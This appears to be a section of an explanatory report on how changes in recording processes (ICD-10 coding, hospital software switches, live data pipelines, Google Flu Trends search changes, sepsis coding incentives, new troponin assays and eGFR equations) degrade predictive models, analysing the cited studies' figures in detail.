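An earlier Sentinel analysis by Woodworth and colleagues, with 11 health plans, shows how a translation can go wrong. It compared new cases in the first three months of 2015 and of 2016:

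| Definition | Heart attack | Ischemic stroke | Angioedema |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9, 2015 | 16,629 | 11,011 | 19,486 |
| ICD-10 from published studies, 2016 | 16,780 | 11,058 | 14,719 |
| ICD-10 from the forward table only, 2016 | 16,391 | 791 | 15,020 |
| ICD-10 from both tables, 2016 | 16,781 | 10,898 | 15,020 |

The forward table converted the ten ICD-9 stroke codes into only 12 ICD-10 codes. It left out many of the more specific codes, along with I63.9, "cerebral infarction, unspecified", which made up 24% to 38% of the stroke codes that the health plans submitted. Adding every ICD-10 code that the backward table links to the original ten expanded the list to 91 codes and recovered nearly all the cases. A hospital that used only the forward table to update a stroke feature would have missed about 93% of its stroke cases, with nothing to trigger a software error.

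Angioedema looked simple to translate, since one ICD-9 code became one ICD-10 code with variants for first visits, later visits and after-effects. Recorded cases still fell by about 23%, and Woodworth and colleagues could not explain why. Recorded hypertension stayed stable, probably because a single code, I10, accounted for 83% to 95% of hypertension code use.

Stable totals are weaker evidence for a risk model than for a disease count, because a code can mark the same number of patients as before but different ones, as the redefined hypertension flag in the previous section showed. Sentinel compared rates before and after the switch, so its results cannot rule this out, even for heart attacks.

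### Changes in coding after the switch

Use of ICD-10 kept changing as people became familiar with it. Borsi (2019), in *Have ICD-10 Coding Practices Changed Since 2015?*, reports learning curves in several groups of codes. Among codes that specify left or right, the shifts were 8.4% for shoulder pain, 8.9% for hip pain and 7.0% for knee pain. Ellis and colleagues also found gradual changes. Recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by a further 23.7%, relative to its earlier trend, in the 26 months after its initial jump.

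According to The Hospitalist, a research letter by Zhu and colleagues found no significant change in the most-used arthritis codes from 2015 to 2021, and so no detectable learning curve. Only 9 of the 425 available codes each accounted for more than 1% of use, and most of the popular ones had "unspecified" or "other specified" in their names. These findings do not contradict Borsi's, because the most-used codes can stay the same while their shares shift by several per cent. They also suggest that much of the added detail in ICD-10 goes unused.

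The ICD-10 code set also changes. CDC's 2018 guide describes the entry for microscopic hematuria as having two rows but prints three, probably because someone split one of the new codes after the text was written. US officials were still meeting to consider revisions in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *CDC Hosts Virtual Chat on Updating Disease Codes*. A model trained only on ICD-10 records therefore still has this problem.

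### A sepsis model trained on the old codes

The health news outlet STAT and researchers at MIT tested how much the switch can damage a model. Their experiment, reported in *AI Gone Astray* by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, used data on about 50,000 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, the part of the Boston hospital database that covers 2008 to 2019. The models used up to 24 hours of data to predict whether sepsis would begin within six hours. For patients who never developed sepsis, the team picked a random time as the "onset" so that the models had comparable data for both groups.

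The team wanted to imitate commercial products whose code is not public. One set of models used the published list of features in the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a major vendor of hospital record software. The list includes vital signs, laboratory results, medications and chronic illnesses. Nine of the features, including diabetes, hypertension and heart failure, came from ICD codes. A second set of models used only age and six vital signs, like a product from the company Dascena.

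For each set of features, the team trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which processes the measurements hour by hour. They trained on patients from 2008–2010 and tested on other patients from those years and on patients from three later periods. They then removed the nine ICD features from the Epic list and trained again. The table gives the average AUROC over three runs.

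| Model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, Epic list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 | −0.204 |
| Network, Epic list without ICD codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 | −0.045 |
| Logistic regression, Epic list | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 | −0.080 |
| Logistic regression, Epic list without ICD codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 | −0.082 |
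| Network, vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 | −0.016 |
| Logistic regression, vital signs and age | 0.687 | 0.696 | 0.682 | 0.640 | −0.047 |

The network that used diagnosis codes ended barely better than guessing, although it received the same vital signs and laboratory results as the network without them. Its performance began to fall in 2014–2016, the period that includes the switch to ICD-10. Removing the codes reduced the drop by about 0.15, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the change of codes was a major cause of decline in the models built on Epic's list.

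That conclusion fits the network but not the logistic regression, which lost 0.080 with the codes and 0.082 without them. Something other than the codes must have caused the regression's decline, and the report points to a fall in microbiology sampling, which affects when a patient counts as having sepsis.

Yang and colleagues do not investigate why the two models reacted so differently. In a logistic regression, each diagnosis adds a fixed amount to the score, so the other features keep their usual effect when the old codes disappear. The network first passes diagnoses and demographics through several layers, where they can interact. Those layers start with batch normalization, which rescales each input according to its spread in the training data. If the ICD-10 codes had their own inputs, these were zero for every patient in 2008–2010, so their spread was zero. Dividing by a number close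 to zero could then turn a 1 into a very large value. In that case, much of the collapse would come from a design choice and not from the loss of medical information.

The codes may not have been worth including in the network. When the team trained and tested on patients from all years mixed, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without. The logistic regression scored 0.724 with them and 0.669 without, although Yang and colleagues say that the codes did not improve overall performance. The supplement gives no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this gap.

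The models were replicas, so these figures do not measure the performance of Epic's or Dascena's products. The experiment also left out retraining by the hospital. A vendor that prepared for October 2015 would presumably have updated its list of codes, so the network's collapse is best read as an example of what can happen without that update.

### Finding the break without a model

Fernández-Narro asked whether an analyst could have seen the break in the Boston data before building any model. The study applied a method called Information Geometric Temporal projection to 239,246 hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019. The method estimates the probability distribution of each year's data, measures the distance between every pair of years, and plots each year as a point, so that years with similar data lie close together. Gradual change appears as a trail of points and sudden change as a gap.

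The study first compressed the data's 61 features into three dimensions, which kept only about 15% of the variation. A different compression method produced the same two clusters of years, with a transition around 2014 and 2015. The share of patients who died in hospital stayed stable, but the relation between some code categories and death changed.

The study also trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, then tested them on every other year. The models mostly did best when the training and test years came from the same coding era. Grouping the years by model performance again gave two clusters, which matched the clusters in the data according to a statistical test. This is limited evidence that the coding change was the cause, because the test uses only 12 years and treats them as independent. Neighbouring years tend to resemble each other, so a gradual change from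 another cause could also produce two matching clusters.

The dates are also uncertain. To protect patients' privacy, MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year window for each admission, so the year the study assigned can be off by one in either direction. This is why the break appears around 2014, although the switch came in October 2015. Fernández-Narro acknowledges that the method of assigning years may have made the break look sharper than it was. Repeating the analysis with the original three-year windows led to the same main conclusions, but the switch falls within the 2014–2016 window, so the repeated analysis cannot show exactly when the data changed.

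The study also had to translate the codes before comparing them. It grouped both versions into shared chapters, but the ICD-9 and ICD-10 chapters do not match well. Most ICD-9 procedure chapters corresponded to a single ICD-10 chapter, "Medical and Surgical", which the study divided into 13 parts. A poor match between old and new chapters would create an abrupt change in the data at the switch even if hospital staff had coded consistently.

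Part of the drop in diagnoses in the Boston study may come from its own mapping of the codes. The study found that circulatory and endocrine diagnoses both became less common after the switch, while Ellis and colleagues found no large jump in insurance claims for any of WHO's diagnosis chapters, including circulatory diseases. The comparison is imperfect, because Ellis and colleagues studied privately insured people under 65 and the Boston data come from hospital admissions. Even if the mapping caused some of the drop, a model that receives its codes through such a mapping would be affected the same way, because the mapping is part of its recording process.

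### ICD-11

Countries are adopting ICD-11, WHO's next revision, at different times. RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025* (2025) reported that more than 45 countries had adopted it or begun the transition. WHO's webinars in September 2026 included talks on death reporting in Rwanda (*From Medical Certification of Cause of Death to Statistics*, 2026) and on Malaysia's implementation (*Using the ICD-11 API*, 2026). On 2 December 2026, the medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that Germany still had no prospect of introducing ICD-11 soon.

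The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS) advises the US health department on such standards. NCVHS (2024) unanimously recommended that the department immediately put one office in charge of coordinating ICD-11 for recording illness.

A US switch to ICD-11 would again split some codes, merge others and leave some without an equivalent. It would affect models trained on a decade or more of ICD-10 records. Because countries would switch at different times, a model trained on international data could also receive ICD-10 and ICD-11 codes at once.

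ICD-11 lets coders build a diagnosis from a cluster of codes, with optional extensions for extra detail, instead of choosing from a list that defines every combination in advance (NCVHS, 2023). Hospitals could differ in how many extensions they add, and a model that used only the main code would miss the rest. Coders often chose "unspecified" arthritis codes in ICD-10, so many may skip the extensions. A missing extension would then not mean that the patient lacked the feature it describes.

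## Changes in record software, data pipelines and logging

The switch to ICD-10 had a national date and official translation tables, but a hospital that replaces its record software has to match the old item names to the new ones itself. Beth Israel Deaconess had to do this in 2008, when its intensive care units moved from CareVue, a Philips system, to MetaVision.

### The 2008 software switch in Boston

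Most researchers who used the Boston data could not train a model on one year and test it on a later one, because the public database shifts each patient's dates by a random interval to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. Nestor and colleagues got permission to see the real year of each admission. They used 21,877 first stays in intensive care from 2001 to 2012, all by patients over 15 and at least 36 hours long. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care (7.4% did) and whether the stay would last more than three days (47.1% did).

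The inputs were 181 laboratory and vital-sign measurements for each hour, plus seven features for gender and race. The team prepared the measurements in four ways:

- Raw: every item number in the database is a separate measurement.
- Compressed: principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, reduces the hourly inputs to 68 weighted sums.
- Grouped automatically: software compares the text description of each item with a medical dictionary and groups the items that share a concept.
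- Grouped by experts: people sort the 181 items into 68 clinical concepts, convert each group to one unit and average the values.

They tried logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and two recurrent neural networks: an LSTM, which is a common design for sequences, and a GRU-D, which is designed for data with many gaps. They trained each model in three ways: on 2001–2002 only, on the year just before the test year, and on all the years before the test year.

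The switch renamed every measurement, so a model trained on raw records up to 2007 has learned only from the CareVue columns. In a MetaVision record, all of those columns are blank, and the patient's readings are in columns that never held a value during training. Only gender and race keep the same meaning.

The table gives results for predicting death with models trained on all earlier years. The drop is the AUROC in 2003, the first test year, minus the AUROC in the worst later year.

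| Model | Average AUROC, raw | Average AUROC, expert groups | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Performance with raw inputs fell rapidly in 2008. The comparison with inputs grouped by experts is good evidence that the renaming caused most of the fall, because both used the same patients, outcomes and types of model. Grouping the columns would have helped little if sicker patients or new treatments had been the main cause. The random forest's remaining drop of 0.06 may reflect real changes in patients or treatments, or changes in measurement that grouping cannot undo.

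Logistic regression seems to have handled the raw inputs better than the random forest did, but its average AUROC was only 0.64, so its score had less room to fall. The LSTM still lost 0.13 with expert groups, and Nestor and colleagues do not explain why. The drops were smaller when the models predicted length of stay, where the random forest lost 0.10 with raw inputs and 0.03 with expert groups.

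### Why automatic grouping did less well

Principal component analysis gave consistently worse results than the raw inputs. It finds columns that vary together, but the MetaVision columns did not vary at all before the switch, so it could not link item 211 with item 220045, although both hold a heart rate. A more flexible compression method gave similar results.

The dictionary method can match items across the switch by comparing their descriptions. It helped logistic regression and the GRU-D to some extent, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. The method also seems to have lost useful information. When the team mixed patients from all years, the random forest scored 0.79 with automatic groups and 0.82 with raw inputs. One item could match several dictionary concepts, which may have blurred some measurements.

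The expert groups had to be made by hand and apply only to this database. For white blood cell count, for instance, someone had to find that CareVue used three item numbers (861, 1127 and 1542) and MetaVision used one (220546). Another hospital would need its own list and clinicians to help write it.

### Slow recovery with yearly retraining

Retraining a model every year may not spare a hospital this work. With raw inputs, most models retrained on all earlier years did not recover quickly. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of MetaVision data.

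Old records still made up most of the training set, so the new columns were blank for most of the patients in it. For three of the four model types, the team also chose the settings that worked best on this mostly old data. The makeup of the training set is a more likely reason than a shortage of new records. With expert groups, the models did about as well after one year of training data as they did at the end, when the training set was ten times larger, so one year of MetaVision records should have been nearly enough to train a good model.

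The GRU-D's performance fell more slowly for patients with private insurance than for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, although insurance was not one of the model's inputs. Results for smaller groups were erratic, so this difference is only suggestive.

### How random splits hid the problem

Researchers usually test a model by assigning patients at random to a training set and a test set. In the Boston data, this puts CareVue and MetaVision patients in both sets. The model learns to use the columns from both systems, which no hospital's model could have done in 2008. The test measures how well it does on two systems it was trained on.

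Nestor and colleagues measured how much testing on random splits inflates a model's score. With raw inputs, the random forest scored 0.82 on random splits but averaged 0.76 when tested on later years. With inputs grouped by experts, the scores were 0.86 and 0.85. The 0.76 average understates the problem because it combines good scores from years before the switch with much worse scores from years after it.

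On the random splits, where time played no part, logistic regression scored 0.71 with raw inputs and 0.85 with inputs grouped by experts. A gap that large was a warning, because it suggests that the raw columns split the same information, as they would if each measurement had two names.

Researchers without access to the dates could still have tested a model across the switch, because the item numbers show which software recorded a patient's data. Gong and colleagues had done so in 2017, but they used the two systems to represent two hospitals, not a change that a deployed model might have to handle.

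### A live data feed in Michigan

The recording process behind a model's inputs can also change on its first day of use, without any change of software. Researchers usually build models from a research database, which receives hospital records after other programs have cleaned and reorganised them. A model in use needs each day's data that same day, so the data must come by a different route. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, use "infrastructure shift" for the resulting difference between data from the same period, caused by how a hospital extracts and processes them.

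Their model predicts which hospital patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that infects the gut. It is a logistic regression with 8,070 yes-or-no features, and it updates each patient's risk score daily. The team trained it on 175,934 admissions to University of Michigan Health from 2013 to 2017, 0.9% of which included an infection.

The training data came from the university's research data warehouse. One program copied most of the records from the hospital's Epic software each night, and another later loaded them into the warehouse. The process took between a day and a week. For live use, the team built a faster route with a delay of less than eight hours, the length of a typical nursing shift, since nurses may enter non-urgent information at any time before their shift ends.

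The model ran live from July 2020 to June 2021, on 26,864 admissions with 188 infections. Clinicians did not see the scores, so the model could not have affected care. Its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.778 on the previous year's warehouse data, which covered 25,341 admissions and 157 infections.

This drop of 0.011 could have come from the new year or from the new data route. To separate the two, the team waited until the warehouse had the 2020–21 records, then extracted the same admissions again, this time from there. This gave them what the test for a recording change requires, which is the same patients on the same days recorded by two processes.

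| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20, warehouse | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| 2020–21, warehouse | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| 2020–21, live | 0.767 | 0.189 |

Going from the first row to the second changes only the year, and going from the second to the third changes only the data route. The AUROC drop therefore divides as follows:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

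The passage of time slightly improved the model's ranking of patients, and infrastructure shift accounted for more than the whole drop. But neither the total drop (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the part due to infrastructure was statistically significant. With so few infections, the study is better evidence that the two causes can be separated than that infrastructure usually matters more.

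By contrast, the Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened more with the change of year (by 0.023) than with the change of route (by 0.003). The conclusion in Ötles and colleagues' abstract that infrastructure was the main cause of the performance gap therefore holds only for AUROC.

Both Brier scores are also very poor, given that predicting a 0.7% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.007. The team compared each patient's highest daily score with the outcome, and those scores were evidently far above the real risk of infection. The model could rank patients, but its scores were not usable as probabilities. This matters for any policy with a fixed threshold, such as the one the team set at the top 5% of scores from 2018–19. Of the patients above it, 3.6% had an infection in the 2019–20 data but only 2.6% in live use, although infections were slightly more common in the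 live year.

### Which inputs differed, and why

For each patient and day, the team compared every feature from the live route with the same feature from the warehouse. Of the 8,070 features, 77% differed at least once and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The risk scores from the two sources had a correlation of 0.9. They differed by 0.5 or more for only 46 admissions, and 41 of these included many days on which the live system failed to run. The system failed on 10 of 356 days. A problem with the admissions data feed also delayed some records between December and February.

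A feature can differ often between the live and warehouse versions without affecting the predictions much. The team therefore replaced one group of live features at a time with the warehouse version and measured AUROC again, using data from July to December 2020. Before any replacement, the AUROC was 0.769.

| Features replaced | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medications from earlier hospital stays | +0.018 |
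| Medications in the current stay | +0.005 |
| Locations in the hospital | +0.003 |
| Laboratory results | −0.001 |
| Earlier diagnoses | −0.002 |
| Vital signs | −0.003 |

Ötles and colleagues illustrate infrastructure shift with the example of staff backdating vital signs. A nurse who measures a temperature at nine and enters it at noon can give nine as the time. The warehouse would then show a nine o'clock reading that no live model could have had at nine. Such entries are a hazard for a model that depends on the timing of vital signs. Surprisingly, they did not explain the performance drop in Michigan, where the live vital signs gave slightly better predictions than the warehouse version.

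Most of the improvement came from medications in earlier stays. Even this history was not settled, because the warehouse runs up to a week behind and the live system had to combine it with newer tables to cover the last few days. The live system also had to work out which earlier visits counted as hospital stays, using a patient class code that staff can change later. The team gives no margins of error for these replacements and had only about half a year of data, so the ranking of the feature groups is tentative.

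Some differences were simple mistakes in the live system. For example, both routes received the same information about a patient's location but converted it into codes differently. Using the same conversion program for both would fix this.

Other differences arise because hospital records keep changing after staff first enter them. Doctors revise the start and end dates of a drug as treatment changes. A laboratory test can get a new name when its first result leads to further testing, and the flag that marks a result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result. A patient's body mass index or home county may also be corrected during the stay. The warehouse holds the corrected version, so a model trained on it learns from information that did not exist at prediction time.

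The team dealt with one such case by replacing drug orders with records of drugs given. Doctors often cancel or change orders, whereas records of doses given rarely change. The feature becomes available later, but it means the same thing in the research data and the live data. A more general solution would be to store the state of the database at every moment, so that researchers could train on what a live model would have seen. Ötles and colleagues point to such a system at Netflix and say that hospital record systems lack the features for it.

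### Google Flu Trends

Web companies' logs have a similar weakness because engineers keep changing the product being logged. Google Flu Trends, which started in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the CDC's weekly figure for the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness (a fever with a cough or sore throat). Google could publish its estimate about two weeks before the official data. According to *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), an account by Google staff, health officials could use such estimates to decide how to stock and distribute vaccines.

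To build the model, Google searched about 50 million queries for those whose weekly frequency had best matched the CDC's figures in the past. It added up the chosen queries as a share of all searches and fitted one equation:

logit(share of visits) = β + w × logit(share of searches)

Here logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and β and w are constants estimated from past data. The estimate depends on a single total, so it rises whenever people type more of the chosen queries, whether or not more people have flu.

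Google saw this happen as soon as the service began. The New York Times published a story that included one of the model's queries, and searches for that query immediately increased. Google kept the list secret after that.

The largest error came in the week starting 13 January 2013, when the model estimated that 10.56% of visits were for flu-like illness and the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Copeland and colleagues treat the 2012–13 season as an exception, since the worst earlier error was only 1.13 percentage points. But that error came in the first week of January 2012, when flu was rare, so the estimate was about 65% too high. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, the political scientist David Lazer and colleagues argue that measuring errors in percentage points hid a problem that had started much earlier. They found the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011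 to September 2013.

### What caused the error

Copeland and colleagues at Google suggest that the error arose because heavy media coverage led worried people to search for flu when they did not have it. The system had "spike detectors" to remove sudden jumps in searches, but Google had designed them for the usual burst of three to seven days after a news story, so they did not remove an increase that lasted all season.

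In *The Parable of Google Flu*, published in *Science* in 2014, Lazer and colleagues proposed a different main cause, which was that Google had changed its own search engine. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, so someone who searched for flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" now returned possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to search for the difference between a cold and the flu.

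Suppose that 1,000 people search for flu in a week and 100 of them then search for a treatment, making 1,100 queries. If Google starts to suggest the treatment search and 400 of the 1,000 make it, the total rises to 1,400, even though no more people are ill. If w is 1, the estimate rises by about 27%.

The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial, and Lazer and colleagues called the changes only a likely cause. The changes came at about the right time, and searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from the flu closely tracked the model's errors. But Google never published the list of queries, so outsiders could not check whether the affected searches were in the model.

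Lazer and colleagues had a stronger case against Google's explanation that media coverage caused the model's errors. Bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009 also received enormous coverage, yet the version of the model that Google used from 2009 fitted those periods relatively well. The errors of 2011–12 also came before the surge in coverage that Google blamed. Google's chart of news coverage against errors supposedly starts in 2004, but Lazer and colleagues note that the news data seem to begin only in 2010, which leaves out both earlier scares.

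Google's attempts to fix the model do not settle the question. When Google refitted the same model with data up to 2012, the estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, still far above 4.52%. The new data included one winter with the new search suggestions, so some improvement would be expected if they were part of the cause. For the 2013–14 season, Google reduced the influence of media spikes and adopted a new statistical method, but the estimated peak was still about 30% too high. Because Google made both changes at once, the result cannot show how much the media had contributed to the earlier error.

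Suggested searches and news coverage would both count as recording changes, because each alters how many searches a given amount of flu produces. A third explanation is the model's choice of queries. In *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), one of whom worked on Flu Trends, rebuilt the model from Google's search data. They calculated how much each query contributed to the rebuilt model's estimates during 21 weeks from December 2011 to April 2012, when those estimates were much too high. The largest share, 24.5%, came from "rsv", the abbreviation for a different respiratory virus, while "flu symptoms" contributed 17.5%.

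People who searched for "rsv" may have meant the same thing by it as in earlier years. The model treated the query as a sign of flu because the two had risen and fallen together in the past. This explanation for that winter is better supported than the others because it rests on the actual queries, but the rebuilt model used 66 of them and was not identical to the one Google ran. It is also compatible with the other explanations, since a model that relies on one total, much of it from a few queries, is vulnerable to anything that affects those queries.

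The same paper shows how hard it is to choose queries by correlation alone. One of its improved models was much more accurate in 2012–13, but the model's most influential group of queries, at 62.3%, centred on "nba injury report". Basketball searches and flu are both common in winter.

Lazer's group later studied which flu searches reflect illness in *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking* (Wojcik, Bijral and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 654 people reported their symptoms and shared their browsing history. Trained reviewers separated searches that a sick person might make from searches about news or history, such as "Obama sore throat" or "Spanish flu". Adding an estimate based on the first kind of search to a forecast from past CDC data reduced the average error from 0.175 to 0.157 percentage points. The gain is modest, but the method gives a reason to expect each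 chosen query to reflect illness, which correlation with past flu seasons does not.

### How bad the flu estimates were in practice

Kandula and Shaman (2019) argue in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* that critics judged the service too harshly. Earlier studies compared its estimates with the CDC's final figures, which are not complete until at least two or three weeks after the week they cover. Because clinics send in some data late, officials first see a partial figure, which can also be wrong. Kandula and Shaman therefore compared Google's errors with those of the CDC's first figures. Excluding 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was 2.5 times as large as the CDC's. In 2012–13 it was 33 times as large, so their defense does not hold for Google's worst season.

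They also showed that much of the error was avoidable. They trained a random forest to correct each new Google estimate, using the estimates and the CDC's figures from the preceding three weeks. This reduced the mean squared error by 80% in 2012–13 and by 44% in the other seasons they tested. Lazer and colleagues had already pointed out that the model's error in one week helped to predict its error in the next, and that Google did not use this information.

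Both corrections could be made without knowing why the searches had changed, but they depended on official figures that arrived every week, soon enough to reveal a growing error. Google ended the service in 2015 without giving a reason.

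## Changes in what clinicians write, order and measure

Changes in how hospital staff code, test and write notes often have no date that the hospital can look up, as it can for a software replacement. The people who maintain a model may never hear of these changes.

### Payment and recorded sepsis

US hospitals mostly receive a fixed payment for each inpatient stay, and the amount depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group. Some secondary diagnoses move a stay into a higher-paying group. A hospital can therefore earn more for the same care by searching its charts more thoroughly for these diagnoses and coding the ones it finds.

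Recorded sepsis cases rose almost immediately after Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups graded by severity. Non-severe cases doubled, severe cases rose 2.8-fold and cases present on admission rose 3.8-fold, according to a study by Gohil and colleagues that Finlayson and colleagues cite in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. Recorded mortality among these patients fell, as it would if coders had begun to include milder cases.

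The number of cases of an illness does not double overnight, so the speed of the change points to coding. A gradual rise is harder to interpret. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) therefore counted sepsis in two ways in the same hospitals, using 7.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2014. One count used the billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock. The other used clinical data and required a blood culture, at least four days of new antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and a sign of organ failure, such as a doubling of creatinine or the start of mechanical ventilation.

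| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases as a share of admissions | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

The clinical figures of +0.6% and −1.3% are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Compounded over five years, the yearly rates give a rise of about 63% in coded sepsis and 3% in clinical sepsis. A model calibrated on 2009 codes would therefore have predicted only about 60% as many cases as were recorded in 2014, although the patients' risk had barely changed.

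Rhee and colleagues also found that, among patients who met the clinical criteria, the share who received a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. This could have raised the coded total by 26% at most, so more than half of the 63% rise must have come from patients who did not meet the clinical criteria. This calculation is rough because it combines adjusted trends with unadjusted shares, but it fits Rhee and colleagues' view that hospitals had begun to recognise less severe cases.

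Payment was probably not the only cause. An earlier study, *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates*, attributes more diligent sepsis coding to both financial incentives and growing awareness among clinicians and coders. Comparing codes with clinical data cannot separate those two causes. The direction of the coding change can also differ between health systems. In *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*, the count based on clinical data rose by 2.8% a year from 2009 to 2018, while the count based on explicit sepsis codes fell by 4.0% a year. A correction derived from US hospitals would therefore have made the Hong Kong figures less accurate.

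When physicians reviewed 510 charts, they found that the clinical criteria had identified about 70% of the sepsis cases and the codes only 32%, but about three in ten of the patients the criteria flagged did not have sepsis. The clinical count also depends on which tests clinicians order. Rhee and colleagues treated a missing laboratory result as normal, so a hospital that tests more patients will find more abnormal results. Hospitals were ordering lactate tests more and more often, so the researchers decided in advance to leave lactate out of the trend analysis. When they included it, the flat trend became a rise of 3.5% a year.

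### A testing habit and the recorded start of sepsis

The intensive care data from Boston contain a larger change in ordering. Yang and colleagues, whose replicas of commercial sepsis models lost accuracy over the same years, counted microbiology samples in 2008–2010 and 2017–2019. Screens for MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium, fell by 86%, from 39,086 to 5,657, swabs by 57%, from 92,304 to 39,677, and blood cultures by 16%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours into the intensive care stay.

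The two changes are connected through the label. A patient counts as having sepsis if a score of organ failure, called SOFA, rises by at least two points close to a "suspicion of infection". The record shows a suspicion of infection when staff order antibiotics and take a microbiological sample at around the same time. The rise in SOFA must fall between 48 hours before that suspicion and 24 hours after it. A simple example shows how the average can move:

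1. Two patients receive antibiotics on admission. The first patient's SOFA score rises by two points at hour 6 and the second patient's at hour 12.
2. Under the old routine, a nurse swabs everyone on admission. Both patients have an antibiotic and a sample, so both count as sepsis cases, and the average onset is hour 9.
3. The hospital drops the routine swab. A doctor who is worried about the second patient sends a blood culture, but nobody takes a sample from the first.
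4. The first patient has the same antibiotics and the same rise in SOFA as before, but no longer counts as a sepsis case. The average onset is now hour 12.

A late culture would not restore the first patient's original onset. If a doctor sent one at hour 60, the window would open at hour 12, after the rise at hour 6, so any recorded onset would be later.

The example matches the two Boston averages by design, and it assumes that a screening swab counts as a sample. Yang and colleagues conclude that the change in sampling helped delay the recorded onset, but they don't report how many patients dropped out of the sepsis group and how many stayed in it with a later onset.

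Their best evidence that the habit changed, and not the infections, is that antibiotic use did not change much. If infections had become rarer or had started later, staff would presumably have given fewer antibiotics or given them later. The fall in sampling was also concentrated in the first 10 hours of a stay and between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., which looks more like a change in routine than in disease. But clinicians told the team that the hospital's new acquisitions and partnerships had changed its mix of patients, and that this could also have altered sampling practices.

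The sample counts also need careful interpretation. Tests for influenza by one older method fell from 4,214 to zero, and one kind of bone marrow analysis fell from 7,442 to zero. Doctors are unlikely to have stopped looking for influenza, so the hospital probably moved to a newer method or filed the results elsewhere. Separate screens for *Staphylococcus aureus*, the species that includes MRSA, rose from 3,609 to 5,608, but this increase offsets only a small part of the missing MRSA screens.

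A later recorded onset also changes the models' inputs. The models used 24 hours of data ending six hours before onset, and Yang and colleagues filled any hours before admission with zeros. A patient with a recorded onset at hour 9 therefore has three hours of measurements and 21 hours of zeros. If clinicians take a swab later or not at all, and the recorded onset moves to hour 12, the same patient has six hours of measurements and 18 hours of zeros.

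Finlayson and colleagues cite a study by Agniel and colleagues in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important to a predictive model than the result.

### A new assay and a new formula

According to Finlayson and colleagues, a positive result on the older tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, almost always meant a heart attack. High-sensitivity tests detect much smaller amounts and are also positive in a variety of other conditions.

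Suppose 100 of 1,000 emergency patients are having a heart attack. The old test detects troponin in 110 patients, 95 of whom are having one. The new test detects it in 400 patients, including all 100. The new test is better at ruling out a heart attack, but the risk for a patient with detectable troponin has fallen from 86% to 25%. A model trained on the old results would still predict a risk of 86%, and an alert based on it would fire for nearly four times as many people.

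The units usually changed too, from nanograms per millilitre to nanograms per litre, so a model that uses the measured value would receive numbers a thousand times too high unless they were converted.

Sometimes the laboratory measures exactly what it did before and only the arithmetic changes. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For a man whose creatinine c is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a widely used equation from 2009 was

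eGFR = 141 × (c/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, multiplied by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

Its 2021 replacement removed race:

eGFR = 142 × (c/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

Here are the results for two 60-year-old men who both have a creatinine of 1.4:

| Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 63 | 58 |
| Not Black | 54 | 58 |

An eGFR below 60 that lasts for three months is a standard sign of chronic kidney disease, and the Black patient's eGFR falls below 60 with no change in his blood. A model trained on the 2009 values would treat his kidneys as worse than before and the other man's as better. These errors partly cancel in a hospital's average eGFR, so someone who watched only that average could miss the change.

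The test for a recording change is easy to apply here, since anyone can put the same creatinine value through both equations. A hospital that stores creatinine can also keep calculating the old eGFR for an old model. Old troponin results can't be recalculated, because nobody can tell from an "undetectable" result what a more sensitive test would have found.

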